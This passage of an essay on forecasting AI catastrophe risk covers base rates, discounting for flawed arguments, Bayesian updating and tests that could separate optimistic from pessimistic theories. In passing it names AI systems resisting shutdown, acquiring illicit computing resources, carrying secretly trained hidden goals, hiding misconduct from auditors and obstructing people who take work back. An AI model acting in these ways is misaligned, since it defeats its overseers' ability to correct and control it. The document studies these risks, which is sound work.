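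The estimated death rate at first contact in the Amazon fell by more than half between 1963 and 2015, even as the outsiders' technological lead grew, so the 1963 rate was not a lower bound for later contacts. A more capable party can cause or avoid more harm, and which it does depends largely on what it wants.

Monotonicity is therefore plausible only if the stronger party's aims stay the same, so past cases set a much weaker minimum for the risk. Suppose that weaker parties lost control of their future in at least half of the cases where a stronger party wanted what they had and did not care about them. If q is the chance that an AI will want what we have and not care about us, the minimum risk is 0.5q. That is 20% if q is 40%, but there is no minimum if q is zero, and we can't learn q from past encounters.

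The assumption is more plausible for disempowerment than for death. As the stronger party gains ability, the weaker one has fewer ways to overrule it, even if the two get on well. There are more whales than in 1980, but they have no more say in whether people hunt them. A stronger party could also choose to give some control back, so even for disempowerment, the minimum applies only to the loss of the power to resist, not to every way the stronger party might use its position.

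People sometimes try to get a minimum probability from smaller disasters instead. *On the Reasonableness of Low Probabilities in Scaled Systems* objects to the common intuition that a rare event with a precedent implies at least a 1% or 5% chance of an unprecedented one that is orders of magnitude larger. Logic supports the objection, because anything that kills everyone also kills at least a tenth of humanity, so extinction can't be more likely than a disaster that kills at least a tenth. Steinhardt's 5% estimate for a disaster of at least that size in the next 25 years is therefore a maximum for extinction from wars, famines and epidemics, if those continue at their past rate. It sets neither a minimum nor a maximum for the probability of extinction from a new cause such as AI.

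### Allowing for a faulty argument

Without a reliable bound, a forecaster has to rely more on mechanistic arguments, and any of these may be wrong. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, show how to allow for that. Let X mean that the catastrophe happens and A mean that the argument about it is sound. Then

P(X) = P(X|A) P(A) + P(X|not A) P(not A)

The argument gives only P(X|A), the probability of the catastrophe X if the argument A is sound. Forecasters have to judge separately how likely the argument is to be sound, and how likely the catastrophe is if it isn't.

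Suppose an argument implies a 90% chance that AI will cause a catastrophe. A forecaster thinks the argument has a 50% chance of being sound and would otherwise use a base rate of 2%. The overall risk is 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.02 × 0.5 = 46%. If the forecaster gives the argument only a 10% chance of being sound, the risk is 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.02 × 0.9 = 10.8%, which is still more than five times the base rate.

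The table repeats the calculation for an argument that the risk is one in a million. All the numbers are invented.

| Risk if the argument is sound | Chance that it is sound | Risk if it is not | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 50% | 2% | 46% |
| 90% | 10% | 2% | 10.8% |
| 1 in a million | 50% | 2% | About 1% |
| 1 in a million | 99% | 2% | About 1 in 5,000 |
| 1 in a million | 99.99% | 2% | About 3 in a million |

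An argument that a risk is tiny has to be almost certainly sound before anyone can accept its estimate. Even with 99% confidence in the argument, the overall risk is about 200 times what the argument implies. Ord and colleagues note that doubt also lowers extremely high estimates. Doubt matters less for moderate estimates, where it might change 10% to 10.001%.

#### How often arguments fail

Ord and colleagues use retractions as a rough guide to how often papers contain serious errors. Journals in a large biomedical database had retracted about 6 in every 100,000 papers. A statistical model gave an estimate of between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if every journal got as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Serious errors must be more common than that, since many never lead to a retraction.

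Errors can enter through the background theory, the model that applies it to the case, or the calculation. In the nineteenth century Lord Kelvin estimated from the Earth's heat that it was 20 to 40 million years old, because the physics of the day did not include radioactivity. The designers of Castle Bravo had an adequate theory but left an important reaction out of their model. NASA lost a Mars probe in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric ones. For the argument to be sound, all three parts have to be right:

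P(A) = P(theory) × P(model, if the theory is right) × P(calculation)

In an argument about AI, the theory might be that capable agents seek power, and the model might describe how companies will train such agents. A forecaster who gives the theory an 80% chance of being right, the model 70% and the calculation 95% should give the whole argument about 53%.

Ord and colleagues applied their method to particle colliders, which some people feared could destroy the Earth. One safety analysis put the risk from a hypothetical substance called strange matter at less than 2 in a billion for each year that a collider ran. The analysis had about 30 steps. If each had a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%, more than a million times the estimated risk. An error would mean that the published figure could no longer be used to show that the collider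 was safe, though it would not mean that the collider was dangerous.

*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰. No human argument is reliable enough to support a number that small. If there were a 1 in 10,000 chance that the argument was flawed, and a one in a million chance of disaster if it was, the risk would be 10⁻¹⁰, which is 10³⁰ times higher than 10⁻⁴⁰.

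Independent arguments can reduce the doubt. Mangano and Steven Giddings gave three arguments that the Large Hadron Collider would not create a dangerous black hole. First, any black hole it made would quickly evaporate. Second, if it did not evaporate, it would probably keep an electric charge, and cosmic rays would already have produced similar black holes that stopped inside the Earth without destroying it. Third, if black holes could be both stable and neutral, any that could consume the Earth quickly would already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see. If each argument independently had a 1% chance of failing, the chance of all three failing would be one in a million. But if all three relied on an assumption with a 0.5% chance of being wrong, that chance would be at least 0.5%. Several arguments for danger from AI similarly share the assumption that training will produce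 agents with open-ended goals, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent.

One objection is that this reasoning would forbid almost anything, since nobody can be completely certain that dropping a pencil won't end the world. Ord and colleagues answer that not dropping it seems just as likely to end the world. *Fundamental Physics, Existential Risks and Human Futures* (2026) adds that, before acting on a tiny probability of an enormous loss, people need a lower limit on the probability, an upper limit on the loss, and a check for equally serious rival dangers. *Big Bang, Low Bar* considers the objection irrelevant to AI, because the probabilities people claim are far from tiny.

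#### The risk if the argument is wrong

The hardest quantity to estimate is the risk if the argument is unsound, as Ord and colleagues admit for the collider. Suppose society would accept 1,000 expected deaths from running it. With 6.5 billion lives at stake and a 1 in 10,000 chance that the safety argument is flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15%. Ord and colleagues thought a figure that low would need its own argument. Many physicists would reply that a disaster requires several unlikely things to be true at once, and that one mistake in a safety report makes none of them likely.

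A forecaster can give a range instead of choosing a figure for P(X|not A). *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, illustrates this with a die that has a star on one side and possibly on three others. The chance of rolling a star is at least 1 in 6, which CSET calls Belief, and at most 4 in 6, which it calls Plausibility. In the formula, the lowest possible risk is P(X|A) P(A), and the highest adds all of P(not A). For the argument that implies 90%, the range is 45% to 95% if the argument has a 50% chance of being sound, and 9% to 99% if it has a 10% chance. The answer of 10.8% therefore depends heavily on the 2% risk assumed if the argument is unsound. If that risk were 30%, the answer would be 36%.

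A base rate is also not quite the right number for P(X|not A), because it averages over past cases of every kind, while P(X|not A) is the risk in a world where this particular argument fails but others may succeed. Forecasters can also easily count evidence twice. A forecaster who distrusts the argument because earlier prophecies of doom failed, and takes the 2% from the same list of prophecies, lowers the estimate twice on the same evidence.

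### Other ways to combine the two

A forecaster can also treat the base rate as a starting point and update it. Bayes' rule does this with odds:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the catastrophe is coming, divided by its probability if it isn't. A base rate of 2% is odds of 1 to 49. Suppose researchers find that AI systems resist being switched off, and this finding is ten times as likely if the catastrophe is coming as if it isn't. The odds become 10 to 49, a probability of about 17%. But if the forecaster chose the reference class because AI systems resist being switched off, the 2% already reflects the finding, and multiplying by ten would count it twice. Treating two reports of the same experiment as separate evidence would also count it twice. The odds would be multiplied by 100, giving a probability of about 67%.

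Another method is to average several models, as Freitas-Groff did with reference classes. Combining models usually helps because their errors partly cancel out. But standard Bayesian averaging assumes that exactly one of the models is right, so as data accumulate it puts nearly all the weight on whichever is closest to the truth. In 2011 Kristine Monteith and three colleagues averaged over mixtures of models instead and got better predictions. Mixtures suit AI, which may turn out to be partly like a tool and partly like a rival species. But Monteith's method learned from data which mixtures worked, and we have no AI outcomes from which to learn the right mixture.

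Double counting is hard to see in an average. In the study by Rosenberg and colleagues, the worried participants' estimate of 20% already drew on the extinction of less intelligent species, so averaging it with a base rate from extinct mammals counts that evidence twice. Averaging the sceptics' 0.12% with a trend from economic history would likewise count the usual slowness of change twice.

Forecasters can also use mechanisms to choose the reference class or to decide when a trend will break. For decades the clock speed of computer chips rose quickly. Robert Dennard and his colleagues pointed out in 1974 that one kind of leaking current would not shrink along with the transistors. The chip industry warned in its 2001 roadmap that it might face obstacles with no known solution as early as 2003, and the rapid rise in speeds ended in about 2004. Even so, the industry kept projecting that speeds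 would grow by about 17% a year until it cut the figure to about 8% in its 2007 roadmap. Engineers had identified the mechanism and roughly when it would matter, but they had overcome so many earlier obstacles that it was hard to know whether this one would stop them.

Adjusting a base rate can count a fact twice if that fact was already used to choose the reference class. Suppose a planner uses only hospitals built by experienced contractors, which ran 30% late on average, and then shortens the forecast because the new contractor is experienced. Someone might also compare AI with dominant species because both seek resources, and then raise the estimate because AI will seek resources. It is safest to write down the facts used to choose the class and leave them out of any later adjustment.

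### Whether more evidence would settle the number

All these methods assume that evidence will eventually correct a poor starting point. *Unprecedented Catastrophes Have Non-Canonical Probabilities*, an essay posted on LessWrong in February 2026, argues that this won't happen with AI, even for a perfect reasoner with unlimited computing power. The essay calls a probability canonical if all reasonable scientific frameworks give roughly the same figure based on the available evidence.

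Asteroid risk is a standard example of forecasting from a mechanism that experts agree on. In February 2025, NASA put the chance that the asteroid 2024 YR4 would hit the Earth in 2032 at 3.1%. Within a week, new measurements of its path had reduced the figure to less than 0.01%. The asteroid was too small to threaten humanity, but astronomers would track a large one in the same way. They agree on the laws of motion, so each observation narrows the range of possible paths, whatever they believed at first.

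An asteroid on a collision course also shows that a known mechanism can be enough for a valid probability estimate, even without earlier occurrences. *Why They Disagree* (2025), which analyses arguments about AI risk, records the claim that a valid estimate needs both, and the asteroid is a counterexample.

According to the essay, people disagree about the mechanism itself in the case of AI, and each safe year fits both optimistic and pessimistic theories. The likelihood ratio between them therefore stays near 1, so someone who started with odds of 9 to 1 for or against the optimistic theory will still have about the same odds after many safe years.

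How much safe years count against a pessimistic theory depends on what the theory predicts. If it gives a 10% chance of catastrophe every year, starting now, then ten safe years are only 35% likely and thirty are 4% likely, so safe years would soon count heavily against it. But most pessimists expect the danger to begin when AI becomes able to overpower people. Safe years before then are as likely under that theory as under an optimistic one, so they can't count against it.

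#### Why averaging may not help

According to the essay, averaging over all reasonable theories does not produce a stable figure, because people with different frameworks disagree about which theories are simple. Simplicity matters because a standard way to set starting probabilities halves a theory's weight for each extra bit needed to write it down. Suppose one group of theories gives a 90% chance of catastrophe and another gives 1%. If the first group takes ten fewer bits to describe in one framework, it gets 1,024 times the weight of the second, and the average is about 90%. If it takes ten more bits in another framework, the average is about 1.1%.

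The essay illustrates this with Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky. Bostrom has compared building AGI to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, and Yudkowsky answered with a parable about a cult that welcomes an asteroid because it might bring immortality. People who think in these two ways might draw opposite conclusions from the same news. If a new model found many unknown security flaws, one person might conclude that AI was outpacing human control, and the other that the shock would prompt governments to act in time.

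The essay uses the economist Charles Manski's idea of partial identification, in which data narrow a quantity to a range but not to a point, so it doesn't conclude that any number is as good as any other. A commenter on *Arguing against having probabilistic beliefs about events which are unprecedented* similarly argues that the range should widen gradually as an event becomes less like past events.

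The essay also argues that forecasters can't define the event precisely. To confirm a "permanent loss of humanity's potential", someone would have to check that humanity never recovers, which no finite simulation can show. Rosenberg and colleagues set a finite limit by counting a collapse as unrecoverable if it lasted a million years, but that is still too long to wait to check a forecast. Forecasters can reduce this problem more easily than the essay suggests by asking whether people will still be able to shut down the most capable AI systems on a given date, though people who had lost that ability might later regain it.

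#### Whether everyday evidence counts

One reader imagined a planet that had never been struck by anything, whose inhabitants see a Moon-sized object heading for them. The reader suggested that they could use physics and geology to work out what would happen. The essay's author agreed, because the inhabitants would know the mechanism. The reader then argued that people already have a great deal of evidence about AI. Arguments about doom rely on claims about algorithms, economics and politics, which others can test against the rest of the world, and an ideal reasoner could follow these disputes to the end. The author replied that, however much data there is, it has to be more likely under one theory than the other to favor either, and that two theories that both explain everything seen so far are equally good.

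The reader has the better case here. The essay proves that evidence can't separate two theories if both predict it equally well, but it assumes that theories about AI do predict the evidence equally well. Theories about whether AI will be dangerous usually include claims about how training shapes a model's goals, and experiments can test those claims. Anthropic found that training a model to give good ethical advice improved its conduct in quite different situations. This result should have surprised someone who thought training produced only narrow habits more than someone who expected it to shape a general character.

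The essay is still right that the passage of time isn't a test. It may also be right that real people will come to agree slowly, because they have less time and patience than an ideal reasoner and because evidence about today's models has to carry over to much stronger ones.

### Observations that would separate the theories

The essay's remedy is for both sides to agree in advance on an event that would come before a catastrophe, and on which way it should move their estimates. It suggests an AI system acquiring $100 million worth of illicit computing resources on its own. Agreeing on the direction matters as much as agreeing on the event. Aaronson's colleagues once named signs that they said would precede a takeover. Those signs would be more useful now if his colleagues had written them down, along with how far each sign should change their minds.

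The cruxes in the study by Rosenberg and colleagues were events of this kind. At least half the participants in each group had a question that was 5% to 10% as informative as being told whether AI would cause a catastrophe. The researchers illustrate this with a sceptic who starts at 1% and thinks an event has a 20% chance of happening. The sceptic's estimate would rise to 3.37% if the event happened and fall to 0.41% if it didn't. The likelihood ratio for the event is about 3.5, so the sceptic does not think near-term evidence is useless. But the researchers expected even the best shared crux to have only a small effect on the gap between the groups, which is closer to what the essay's argument implies.

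Researchers who lack a precise probability can still ask which assumptions matter and what evidence would change their assessment, as *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) recommends. The table lists some observations that would be evidence for or against the disputed mechanisms.

| What to observe | Evidence of greater danger | Evidence of less danger |
|---|---|---|
| Misconduct as models become more capable, with the same training methods | It becomes more frequent or more harmful | It becomes rarer and milder |
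| Conduct when a model could gain by breaking rules and sees no sign of a test | Worse than in known tests | The same as in known tests |
| Searches for hidden goals that another team has secretly trained into a model | Auditors usually miss the goals | Auditors usually find them |
| Attempts to take important work back from AI systems | The systems obstruct the change, or nobody can do without them | People take over again at a modest cost |

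The searches for hidden goals are especially useful because researchers know what was hidden, so they can measure how often auditors miss it. They can repeat the exercise on each new generation of models to see whether auditors are keeping up. Results on misconduct are harder to interpret, since a fall in detected misconduct could mean that models behave better or that they hide more. A fall is less ambiguous if auditors have a good record of finding what other teams have hidden.

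A test that both sides accept may be peripheral to their main disagreement. *The role of active inference in conscious awareness*, part of a joint project between scientists with rival theories of consciousness, warns of this risk for tests on which every theory makes a prediction. For AI, both sides might agree on what it would mean if a model cheated at coding, and still disagree about whether a model that could take control would do so.

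A good test is also unlikely to produce quick agreement. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* asked scholars whether joint projects with their opponents had changed anyone's beliefs. About 34% reported a change, 24% reported none, and 41% gave more complicated answers. Some in the last group said they had learned when their own theory held and when their opponent's did. People who disagree about AI could make similar progress by finding out, for example, which kinds of training produce good conduct that lasts when a model could gain from misbehaving.
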